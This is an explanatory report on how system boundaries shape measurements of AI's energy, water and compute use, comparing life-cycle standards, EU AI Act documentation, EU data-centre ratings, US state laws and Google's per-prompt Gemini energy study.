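# Choosing system boundaries when measuring AI's energy, water and compute use for regulation

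## What is a system boundary, and why does a regulator need one?

A system boundary determines which processes and resource flows count towards a footprint, which is the total energy, water, emissions or other burden assigned to a product, service or organisation. The boundary for an artificial intelligence (AI) system may include only the chips that do the arithmetic, or it may also include the building that cools them, the power stations that supply the building and the factories that made the chips. The same system has a different footprint under each choice, so a law that taxes, caps or publicises AI's use of energy, water or computation has to specify the boundary as well as the unit of measurement.

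Regulators care because data centres use a growing share of United States electricity. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) cites laboratory estimates that they took 1.9 percent in 2018 and 4.4 percent in 2023, and a projection of 6.7 to 12.7 percent for 2028. How much of this counts as AI's use depends on the boundary. In *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022), the OECD called for common measurement standards and warned that AI computing is hard to separate from other data-centre computing.

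### From the chip to the power station

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, a server in a data centre runs a trained model to produce the answer, a step engineers call inference. Before that, developers had to train the model on large amounts of data. Both jobs run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, but ordinary processors, memory, storage and network equipment also draw power. The electricity all this equipment uses is called IT energy. Almost all of it turns into heat, which fans, pumps, chillers or evaporating water carry out of the building. Transformers and backup batteries lose some additional power before it reaches the equipment.

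Outside the data centre are the power stations that supply it, which may also burn fuel and evaporate water. Its hardware depends on mines, chip factories and freight, and is eventually scrapped. Analysts call the impacts of making, moving and discarding hardware and buildings embodied, and the impacts of running them operational. The OECD treats all these stages as direct impacts of AI computing. It puts the effects of what people do with AI in a separate, indirect class, which includes benefits such as better-run electricity grids and harms such as wasteful consumption.

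Even someone who wants to count only electricity has to decide where to put the meter. A sensor inside a GPU measures that chip but not the memory and processors around it. A meter on the rack measures whole servers. The building's main meter measures everything, but it cannot show how much each model used. Kim and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to multiply the equipment's power by its running time and by a factor for the building's overhead. Multiplying the result by the emissions per unit of electricity gives a carbon footprint. Both the energy estimate and the footprint depend on whether "power" means the GPU alone or the whole server.

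### The vocabulary of life-cycle assessment

Engineers in other industries long ago developed life-cycle assessment (LCA) to deal with this problem. LCA adds up the environmental burdens of a product or service from raw materials to disposal. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) govern it. ISO 14040 sets out the principles, and ISO reviewed it in 2022 and left it in force (ISO, 2006). ISO 14044 sets out the detailed requirements. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality (BBSQ) has circulated the text of both for public comment, as *Environmental management* (BBSQ, 2023) and *FDBNS 14044:2006* (BBSQ, 2025).

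In these standards, a unit process is the smallest step for which a study collects data on inputs and outputs. Etching a chip or running a server could each be a unit process. The system boundary is a set of criteria specifying which unit processes belong to the system.

An analyst also has to assign the footprint to a quantity of service, called the functional unit. ISO 14040 gives the example of paper towels and hot-air dryers. A kilogram of paper can't be compared directly with a cubic metre of hot air, but an analyst can compare how much of each is needed to dry the same number of hands. For AI, the unit might be one answered prompt or one trained model, and the sensible choice depends on who is asking. In *Position*, which applies LCA to AI models, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) suggest that a developer might assess a whole family of models, while a user would rather know about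 a batch of processed queries. They also find the energy figures published by OpenAI and Google hard to compare, because it is unclear what workloads the figures describe.

Allocation is the rule for dividing a shared burden, such as the electricity used by data centre servers that sit idle between requests, among those who share it. Under ISO 14044, an analyst should first try to avoid allocation, either by splitting the shared process into parts and measuring each, or by widening the system to include everything that shares the process. If that isn't possible, the analyst should divide the burden by a physical relationship, and only failing that by something like economic value. The shares must add up to the whole. If every user of a server picks the rule that gives it the smallest share, part of the server's electricity is assigned to no one.

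Fernandez and colleagues show what allocation looks like for one unit of AI service, here a single answer:

burden per answer = burden of running the answer + (hardware time used ÷ hardware lifespan) × burden of making the hardware + (burden of experiments and training ÷ all answers in the model's lifetime)

The number of answers a model will give over its lifetime is a forecast until the model retires, so a developer who doubles the forecast halves the training burden assigned to each answer without changing actual resource use. Fernandez and colleagues divide the hardware term by time, and they describe how best to attribute it as an open research problem.

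A life cycle assessment has four phases. In the goal and scope phase, the analyst states the purpose, audience, functional unit and boundary. In the inventory phase, the analyst collects data on flows, measured in units such as kilowatt-hours, litres and kilograms. In impact assessment, the analyst converts those flows into effects such as global warming, and in interpretation, checks the results and draws conclusions. Analysts go back and forth between the phases, and often redraw the boundary once they see which flows are large.

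According to the BBSQ text of ISO 14044, an analyst may drop a stage or an input only if this does not significantly change the study's overall conclusions, and must state and explain the omission. A cut-off based on mass alone can miss important inputs. In a server, for instance, it could exclude the silicon, which weighs a few grams in a machine of many kilograms. The standard also requires anyone comparing two systems to use the same functional unit and equivalent boundaries. Before telling the public that one product is better than another, they must submit the study to a critical review that includes interested parties.

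A regulator cannot simply order firms to follow ISO 14040 and 14044. One reason is that ISO 14040 is "not intended for contractual or regulatory purposes", according to the first page of the BBSQ edition. The more important reason is that the boundary has to fit the study's goal, which whoever commissions the study chooses and a critical review cannot validate. That freedom is reasonable for a researcher, but a regulated firm could use it to choose a goal that leaves its largest burdens outside the boundary and still comply with every clause. A rule therefore has to set the goal and scope itself and leave the firm to fill in the inventory.

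### Company and building metrics

Firms more often report by company than by product. The usual scheme, from GHG Protocol, which sets standards for greenhouse gas accounts, sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a firm's own emissions, for example from its backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including the manufacture of its servers. The scopes do not overlap within one firm's accounts, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions*, but the same emissions can appear in two firms' accounts, since a power station's scope 1 emissions are its customers' scope 2 emissions. The scope also depends on ownership. Kim and colleagues note that a company records the emissions from training a model in scope 1 or 2 if it uses its own data centre, and in scope 3 if it rents cloud computing.

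These boundaries are under revision. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) include a working draft that would stop firms from counting facilities in proportion to their ownership share, require scope 3 reporting, and cap exclusions from scopes 1 and 2 at one percent of each. The draft is not final, and GHG Protocol (2026) has since announced that it will merge its corporate standards with ISO's, with public consultation planned for the second quarter of 2027.

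Data-centre operators have metrics of their own, and an example helps here. Imagine a data centre that uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of IT energy a year, a gigawatt-hour being a million kilowatt-hours. The example is pure invention, with round numbers for easy arithmetic, and describes no real site. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total energy divided by IT energy, is 1.2. The building therefore draws

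100 GWh × 1.2 = 120 GWh a year,

of which 20 GWh goes to cooling, power losses, lighting and the like. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead at all.

PUE does not measure how much useful work the servers do. They could be fully loaded or half idle, and the efficiency of their chips affects the ratio only by changing the denominator, IT energy. That denominator also has a boundary. *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2025), the proof of the second edition of ISO's PUE standard, counts fans and pumps inside the server racks as IT equipment and cooling outside them as overhead. If the invented operator moved 5 GWh of cooling work from the room into the racks, IT energy would rise to 105 GWh, the total would stay at 120 GWh, and PUE would improve to 1.14 with no electricity saved.

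ISO states that PUE "shall not be used to compare different data centres" because climate, equipment and backup arrangements differ too much. However, its sales page for the finished edition, *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), advertises the standard as making it easier to compare facilities "across organizations". Regulators should follow the standard and not rank sites by PUE.

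*Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)* (Patterson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2011) proposed WUE as a companion to PUE. Both metrics came from The Green Grid, an industry group. WUE divides a data centre's water use by its IT energy, giving litres per kilowatt-hour. The water part of ISO's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2022) defines water use as the water that enters the site minus the water that leaves it. The ratio excludes the water that power stations use, which is counted under a separate factor.

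Operators do not all follow that definition. Some report the water they withdraw and others the smaller amount they consume, according to Jonathan Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a study of twenty leading operators. Seven of the twenty publish no WUE. Amazon Web Services paid for the study and had the lowest WUE, which is a reason for caution about the ranking but hardly about the number of operators that publish no WUE.

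### Different officials need different figures

Suppose the invented data centre asks to open in a dry valley. The local water authority has to know how much water the site will take from the valley's own sources, and whether it will take most of it in the hottest weeks, when other demand is also high. An annual WUE averages over the seasons, which is why ISO defines a separate peak version. The authority would also like to know how much of the supply is drinking water and how much is treated wastewater, but Koomey says published figures almost never separate the two. The authority does not need to count water that evaporates at a power station in another river basin, though that water may be the larger part of the total in a national study of AI's water use. Fernandez and colleagues say that estimates of language models' water use differ by orders of magnitude partly because some include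 this water and others omit it.

A grid planner needs to know how much power one place will draw several years ahead. Over a year, 120 GWh is an average draw of 13.7 megawatts. A planner who received only the IT figure would provide 11.4 megawatts, which is too little even before allowing for peaks. It doesn't matter to the planner whether the servers are training a model or answering questions, and the factory that made them is on another grid. The planner does need a total for the whole sector, because power lines take years to build. Fernandez and colleagues accept that need but point out that sector forecasts combine individual workloads, so nobody can use them to judge a particular model. The forecasts are also uncertain, with expected annual growth in demand differing by a factor of more than four.

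A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a climate regulator, unlike the water authority, needs a boundary that includes the power stations and, ideally, the chip factories. A wider boundary raises the risk of counting a tonne twice. For example, adding up the scope 1 and scope 2 reports of every firm in a country would overstate the country's emissions. The regulator must also decide whether to assign each data centre a share of existing emissions or to estimate how much a new one adds, and the two figures can differ widely.

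A buyer choosing between two models needs a figure from each supplier for the same task, measured within the same boundary. Site totals don't help, because the supplier with the larger data centre may well use less energy per answer. A narrow boundary can be enough if both suppliers use it and what it leaves out would not reverse the ranking.

LCA leans toward wide boundaries because they expose burdens that a firm has moved from one stage to another. But the widest boundary is not always the best choice, because a single all-inclusive total would be of no use to the water authority in the valley and would mix metered electricity with estimates about distant factories. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed the tools for measuring AI's carbon footprint, likewise conclude that no single method is correct for everyone and that the choice should depend on the measurer's goals and constraints.

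A narrow boundary can miss resource use that shifts outside it, which a wider boundary would count. Evaporating water on site often lowers a data centre's PUE, so a rule that covers only energy rewards operators for using more water. Resource use can also shift between stages of a model's life. Reasoning models do more computing for each answer and can reach a level of performance that would otherwise have taken more training. A regulator who counted only training would record low electricity use for such a model, however much it used to produce answers.

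## What do current rules ask firms to count?

European Union law requires firms to count little beyond training for AI models. For data centres, it requires them to count the electricity and water that enter the building, whatever the servers are used for. These rules come from separate laws, and nobody has to reconcile the resulting figures. The United States has no federal equivalent of either, though some state laws include parts of these requirements.

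### The EU AI Act: counting by model

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document the information listed in its Annex XI, including each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider who doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do, and the Commission identifies them mainly by how much computation went into training them. Providers who release a model under an open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from this documentation requirement unless the model is among those the Act classes as most capable, models with "systemic risk".

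Annex XI does not specify what a model's energy consumption includes. It could mean one successful training run, or it could also include failed runs, cooling and years of answering questions. In practice, the boundary comes from the Code of Practice, voluntary guidelines that industry, civil society and academics drew up to help providers comply. The *Model Documentation Form*, a template in its transparency chapter, has four fields on energy.

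The Form has one field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures, and another for how the provider measured or estimated it, with a recommended length of 100 words. Neither field specifies whether training includes experiments and abandoned runs, or whether to measure energy at the chip, the server or the building. If a developer used 10,000 megawatt-hours of IT energy in the invented data centre with a PUE of 1.2, it could enter either 10,000 or 12,000 and explain its choice in the method field.

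A provider may also enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate training energy because a compute or hardware provider has withheld critical information. It must then disclose what type of information it lacks. The clause is meant for developers who rent their computing and never see an electricity meter. But another field in the same Form requires the provider to report how long training took in hardware days, and gives as an example 400,000 days on Nvidia's A100 chip and 200,000 on its newer H100. Nvidia rates the data-centre versions of these chips at up to 400 and 700 watts, so anyone can do the arithmetic:

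(400,000 × 24 h × 0.4 kW) + (200,000 × 24 h × 0.7 kW) ≈ 7,200 megawatt-hours.

The result is rough because it leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling, and assumes that the chips ran at full power throughout. Annex XI still allows this kind of estimate, and a provider that can fill in the hardware days will rarely have a good reason to leave the energy field empty.

The Form has no energy field for inference. The provider reports the computation needed for a benchmark task, in floating point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic), and describes the task and the hardware. The Form's example of a task is generating 100,000 tokens, the words or word fragments a model produces one at a time. There is a fair argument for leaving energy out, because the electricity used to produce an answer depends on which chips run the model and how many requests they handle at once, and the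 company running the model is often not the one that built it.

The benchmark misses most of what a regulator would want to know. The Form has no field for how many answers the model gives, so an official cannot calculate a total from the benchmark. The provider also picks the task. If it picks one with a fixed number of tokens, it can report the same computation for a reasoning model as for an older model, even if the reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens per question.

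Few people will see even these figures. The AI Office (the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) and national authorities can obtain the training energy and the inference benchmark only on request. A request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office can see training computation to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the Form, but none of the energy fields. Confidentiality rules cover whatever the authorities obtain, and completing the Form does not make its contents public, so buyers cannot use the Form to compare the energy use of models.

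### The complaint about "N/A"

In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman about the "N/A" clause. He argued that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes its transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He had already written to the Commission and suggested amending the Code to match the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

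The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry, described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She asked the Commission to address the energy concerns and to clarify why it believes it cannot assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the Code general validity across the EU. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March 2026. An Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order them, and no outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026.

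Lagodinsky has the better case on the wording. Annex XI already allows providers to estimate missing data, and it has no exemption for those who find even that too hard. The Commission's reply concerned its own powers and did not defend the clause. Lagodinsky also wanted the Commission to adopt the implementing act so that the Code would apply uniformly. But if the Commission approved the Code without removing the clause, the exemption would gain general validity too.

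The Commission may also settle the boundary through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, which the Act lets it use to detail how providers must measure and calculate energy. It has commissioned a study on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the accompanying consultation covered development, training and inference. The consultation asked respondents whether they could get the necessary data and which indicators of AI performance would be suitable. The study is also meant to help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that such a label would need new legislation because the Commission lacks a legal basis for it under the AI Act.

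### EU data-centre rules: counting by building

The EU's rules for buildings come from the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out what operators must report to a European database for data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later reports are due by 15 May each year. The invented data centre has an average IT load of 11.4 megawatts, more than twenty times the threshold.

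The indicators listed in Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) include total energy consumption, renewable energy, water input, reused waste heat, and the refrigerants in the cooling equipment. They apply whatever the computers are used for, so a bank's servers count in the same way as a chatbot's. The boundary includes both training and inference, though the data are not broken down by model. It excludes the building's construction and the manufacture of its servers.

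Draft amendments in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (March 2026) would require operators to measure total energy where it enters the data centre, before the switchgear that switches between supplies, and to include fuel for backup generators and cooling. If the data centre occupies part of an office block, operators would count only the computer rooms and the equipment that serves them.

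The draft lets an operator subtract the energy that heat pumps and similar equipment use to warm waste heat before sending it to a neighbour, which lowers the reported PUE. If the invented data centre added heat pumps that use 6 GWh a year on top of its 120, its PUE would be 1.26 without the deduction and stay at 1.20 with it. The deduction is a reasonable way to assign the energy use to whoever benefits, because the heat replaces fuel elsewhere. But no one counts the 6 GWh unless it appears in the heat network's accounts.

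The July draft also moved the meter for IT energy from the power distribution unit, which feeds many racks, to the racks themselves. This would raise PUE, although the law firm Linklaters expects it to improve PUE in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). If 2 GWh is lost as heat between the distribution unit and the racks, measured IT energy falls from 100 to 98 GWh while total energy stays at 120 GWh, so PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.22.

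### From reporting to grades

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a second regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It uses the reported data to give every covered site two grades from A to G, one for PUE and one for WUE. The Commission's March draft set these classes:

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) |
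|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

Linklaters found the label's scales unchanged in July, and the adopted version keeps the same limits for A and G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The water figure is based on fresh water entering the site, whereas the 2024 rules had operators report drinking water. The label also shows the sources of a site's electricity, its services to the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. A dispute over nuclear power delayed the scheme in June, Giordano and Pollet (2026) reported in *EU delays data center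 sustainability label after heavy criticism*. The July draft then gave nuclear energy its own indicators.

The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Before the regulation can enter into force, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to object. Counted from adoption, that period ended around 21 November 2026, although either institution can extend it by two months. No objection has been reported.

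The database will generate the labels automatically from the figures operators submit, with no audit required first. The draft rules let an operator report that it holds third-party certification, and a review due by the end of 2028 may consider partial auditing. Small changes in where an operator sets the boundary can therefore change a grade. The hypothetical data centre would get a B for energy, and shifting 5 GWh of cooling work into its racks would raise that to an A.

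The labels will be public, but the rest of what operators report will stay confidential, according to *Sustainability of data centres* by Agence Europe, which obtained the July draft. This matters because a grade is a ratio and does not change with size. If the invented data centre doubled in size at the same efficiency, its electricity use would rise from 120 to 240 GWh and its grade would still be B. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and every new site could earn an A while total demand keeps rising. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures of 68 terawatt-hours for 2024 and 114 for 2030 (a terawatt-hour is a thousand GWh).

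Journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked for the full set of indicators in all 27 member states. They have since taken the Commission to the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information. They argue in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that the Commission holds actual figures on each site's electricity, water and waste heat, but publishes ratios that "conceal more than they reveal". They are a party to the dispute, but the label's design supports their claim on this point. A label could show the water authority in the dry valley that the invented site uses water efficiently, but not how much water it takes.

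### How many sites report?

According to Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, a Commission official told reporters that only half of the 770 data centres required to report their energy and water use did so this year. The figure of 770 is doubtful. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Les énergies renouvelables représentent 87% de l'énergie consommée* summarises a June 2025 Commission technical report in which about 770 sites, roughly a third of the EU's data centres, took part in the reporting scheme. If 770 is the number of sites that reported in an earlier round, the number required to report is probably larger, and the share that complied this year could be well below half.

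Many sites are missing from the database, probably not at random, since operators with poor figures have more reason not to report. The averages the Commission publishes from this data may therefore make the industry look better than it is, and they would be a weak basis for a legal limit.

The Commission is already consulting on such limits. Its consultation on minimum performance standards, opened alongside the labels, runs until 14 December 2026. The proposed thresholds, as Mereu reports them, would require existing data centres to have a PUE below 1.5 by 2030. New ones would need a design PUE below 1.3 and a measured PUE below 1.4 within three years of opening. WUE could not exceed 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour by 2030, and all energy would have to be renewable. On the label's scale, an existing site would need at least a D for energy and a C for water.

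The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) schedules a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and Council would then have to negotiate it, so Mereu is wrong to expect the standards to become binding that quarter. The proposal is also due before the supporting study ends, since the study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months. Several industry associations, including the German internet industry's eco, have asked the Commission to pause until it has verified data from several reporting cycles. They have an interest in delay, and their own industry has to supply some of the missing data, but a limit based on unaudited reports from half the sites would be easy to challenge.

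### Should the grades allow for climate?

Industry's main objection to the labels is that the classes are the same everywhere. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complains that the scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and in southern Spain. It adds that operators who improve their water grade may have to use more electricity for cooling, and so cause more emissions. Microsoft made a similar case about water before the Commission adopted the scheme. According to CircleID, it proposed a best class below 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour and a worst class above 2.0. A site that uses 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour would have been in Microsoft's top class but gets a C under the Commission's scheme.

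The Commission's answer is that every label will come with a document explaining how climate, size, age and local water stress affect the figures. The draft label also includes the site's cooling degree days, a measure of how much cooling the local weather requires. CCIA Europe correctly replies that neither addition changes the grade. The Commission says it mainly intends the scheme for comparisons within a region.

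Whether the objection holds depends on what the grade is for. If it is meant to show how well a company runs its cooling, a uniform scale is unfair to a good operator in Seville, and ISO's warning against comparing data centres by PUE applies. If it is meant to help an investor decide where to build, adjusting for climate would hide the fact that a site in a hot place needs more energy or water. Publishing grades for both energy and water, as the Commission does, lets readers see the trade-off between them, because an operator that evaporates water to save electricity gains on one scale and loses on the other.

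### What falls between the two EU regimes

Neither regime covers all of AI's energy use. Suppose a company trains a model in Virginia and answers a French user's question from a server in Ireland. The training energy belongs in the Model Documentation Form, which covers a model wherever its provider trained it. The electricity for the answer is included in the Irish building's total, with no link to the model. If the server is in Virginia instead, neither regime counts the energy for the answer. Only the building rules count water, and neither regime counts chip manufacturing.

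### The United States

US federal law does not require AI companies or data centres to report in either of these ways. Two bills in Congress deal with the subject, the Data Center Oversight Act and the AI Environmental Impacts Act of 2026. The second would cover sites above 50 megawatts, a hundred times the EU threshold. The invented data centre, with an average total draw of 13.7 megawatts, would fall well below 50 megawatts, as would many real ones.

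The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, is working on its own data collection from data centres. It has reason to be careful about procedure. In early 2024 it used emergency powers to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, and a Texas trade group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. Within weeks the agency had dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

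State laws already in force set their own boundaries. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers who want to connect 75 megawatts or more to the grid at a single site. They must tell the utility about their backup generators and about any similar request they have made elsewhere in the state, because developers often apply in several places for one project. The law is designed for grid planning, so it applies whether the customer trains models, runs them or does something else.

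California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023, by contrast, covers whole companies. Those that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion must publish their scope 1 and 2 emissions starting in 2026 and add scope 3 in 2027. This boundary is wide enough to include the factories that made a company's chips, but readers cannot separate AI's emissions from the rest of the company's.

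The rules that governments have adopted so far compare as follows.

| Rule | Unit | Stages | Resources | Threshold | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI, as applied through the Model Documentation Form | One model | Training; inference only as a benchmark of computation | Energy, computation | General-purpose AI models; most open-source models exempt | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
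| EU data-centre reporting | One data centre | Operation, all workloads together | Energy, water, waste heat, refrigerants | 500 kilowatts of installed IT demand | Authorities; the public sees aggregates |
| EU rating scheme (first labels due by August 2027) | One data centre | Operation, all workloads together | Energy and water, as ratios | 500 kilowatts; smaller sites may volunteer | Public |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | One site's grid connection | Operation | Electricity demand, backup generation | 75 megawatts | Utility and grid operator |
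| California Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act | One company | Operation and value chain | Greenhouse gas emissions | Annual revenue above $1 billion | Public |

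## How much energy does one AI answer use, and where does the count stop?

A typical text question to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity in May 2025, a little less than a television uses in nine seconds. Counting only the chips that run the model, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, gives 0.10 Wh. Both figures come from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google staff. It was the first to report metered energy per answer from the AI systems a large company runs for its users. The EU and US rules now in force do not require companies to publish either figure, so the public depends on what companies choose to measure.

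### How Google metered an answer

Google's staff began by listing every model that serves the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify, rank and route requests. Company records showed which machines ran each model, for how long, and how much of that time they sat idle. Each machine has a host tray, which holds ordinary processors and memory, and one or more trays of accelerators, the chips that run the model. At Google these are GPUs or the company's own equivalent, the TPU. Meters on the power supplies recorded what the trays drew. For each model, the researchers then calculated

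energy per prompt = (machine power × time assigned to the model × PUE, added up over all machines and hours) ÷ number of prompts.

Each measurement lasted at least a day, so prompts still running at the start or end hardly affected the result. The total was split into idle energy (each machine's idle power multiplied by its idle time), building overhead (taken from the PUE), and the remainder, which was divided between accelerators and host in proportion to their power.

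| Layer | Energy per median prompt | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 0.14 Wh | Power-supply meters |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh | Power-supply meters |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh | Idle power × idle time |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh | Campus PUE, about 1.1 |
| Data-centre network | Left out | | Estimated to be negligible |
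| External network | Left out | | Outside Google's control |
| User's device | Left out | | Outside Google's control |

The paper also leaves out training and data storage, and it gives carbon and water figures that depend on further boundary choices.

### Outward from the chip

Researchers outside the big companies usually start with a sensor inside the GPU, which Nvidia's software can read. *Pimp My LLM* (2026), a study of how settings affect a model's energy use, takes the GPU's power from that software and the CPU's energy from a counter built into the CPU. Google's meters are on the power supplies, so its accelerator layer probably includes some losses that a chip sensor would miss. Both methods require access to the machine, so outsiders test models they can download and run themselves.

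Researchers who have only a GPU reading multiply it to cover the other layers. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) samples GPU power ten times a second, assumes that GPUs take 70 to 80 percent of a server's energy, and applies a PUE of 1.2, which gives a multiplier of about 1.5. That figure uses the 80 percent share. At 70 percent, which is the accelerators' share in Google's working machines, the multiplier would be 1.71. Google's measured ratio, which includes idle machines but reflects a much lower PUE, is 1.72. MIT Technology Review, reporting on benchmark results, doubled the GPU figure. For a chip reading of 0.14 Wh, a multiplier of 1.5 gives 0.21 Wh per prompt and a multiplier of 2 gives 0.28 Wh, which is a third higher only because of the choice of multiplier.

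Idle machines are harder to assign, because no particular prompt uses them. Companies keep them ready for surges in traffic and for breakdowns. At Google they add about 12 percent to the energy of the working machines. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026), which models AI use at Australian universities, uses a higher figure. It allows 8 percent for changes in demand over the day and 10 percent for spare capacity, which combine to 19 percent. A company with fewer customers may well have a larger share of idle time. If a company assigned its reserve to no product, that electricity would be missing from every per-answer figure it published, although the building's main meter would still record it.

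Google says its data-centre network uses negligible energy for a text prompt but publishes no upper limit. Garland and Heneghan allow 10 percent for the network, based on the specifications of an Nvidia reference system. Applied to Google's working machines, that would be 0.02 Wh, as much as Google counted for cooling. This allowance is also an assumption, but Google has the meters to measure the actual figure.

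Nobody seems to have published a measured figure for the external network or the user's device. The device could easily be the largest layer. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 0.24 Wh in 29 seconds, which is less time than many people take to read an answer. Google leaves out the network and the device because it doesn't control them. That boundary is reasonable for a rule meant to change what Google does, and it avoids attributing to the company the energy of a laptop that would have been on anyway. Someone who wanted to know how much electricity a question causes would have to consider the network and the device too.

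Elsworth and colleagues use the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh, a factor of 2.4, to argue for a standard boundary, but the boundary accounts for only part of the gap. The lower figure also comes from a different sample, the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, which the researchers chose to imitate the busy machines of a benchmark test. Across the whole fleet, the accelerators alone use 0.14 Wh per prompt, so the wider boundary raises the figure by a factor of 1.72 and the change of sample raises it by 1.4. In the efficient tenth, all the layers together use 0.17 Wh. If a regulator fixed the boundary but let firms choose the sites, a company could still publish 0.17 Wh when its fleet's figure is 0.24.

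### What the critics objected to

Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* welcomes the metered data in Google's study but identifies several gaps. The study doesn't define a prompt or give percentiles or energy per token. It covers only text, although people increasingly ask assistants to analyse files or make images and video. It includes the Gemini app but not the AI answers in Google Search or the service through which other businesses use the models. Mytton also asks whether the study includes data centres that other firms run for Google.

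AI Singapore's *Is Google's Reveal of Gemini's Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) criticizes Google for releasing no underlying data, without which nobody can check the results. Google told The Verge that it had not submitted the paper for peer review but was open to doing so, and declined to answer other questions on the record. Google says its figures represent the average user's experience, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses*.

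The objection about data matters most for regulation. The method is clear enough for an auditor to repeat the calculation, but only with access to the logs. Google's defence that the figures reflect the average user is weaker, because the published number is not an average over users or prompts.

### The middle prompt and the average prompt

The paper calls the serving computer its functional unit, but in LCA a functional unit is a quantity of service, which a computer is not. The paper reports energy per prompt, using a kind of median. For each day, the researchers calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts along the ranking until they reached the halfway point. The "median" is the average for the model that answered the prompt at that point.

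An invented assistant shows the effect. It receives 100 prompts. A small model answers 60 of them at an average of 0.2 Wh, and a large reasoning model answers the other 40 at 3 Wh. By Google's method the median is 0.2 Wh. The electricity used is

(60 × 0.2) + (40 × 3) = 132 Wh,

or 1.32 Wh per prompt, nearly seven times the median. If the company sent 49 prompts to the large model, the median would still be 0.2 Wh, though the electricity would have risen to 157 Wh. With 51 prompts it would jump to 3 Wh.

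Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts, those with very long texts or those sent to underused models, use a disproportionate amount of energy and raise the mean. They argue that the mean would misrepresent a typical user. The median is the right figure for a user worried about the energy one question uses. A grid planner needs the mean, because total energy use is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts, and that total includes the energy-intensive prompts that barely affect the median.

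The same problem affects the paper's claim of progress. Energy for the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. The researchers attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Part of the fall may have come from the median prompt moving to a smaller model. Google published neither the number of prompts nor the total energy, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini's electricity use went up or down.

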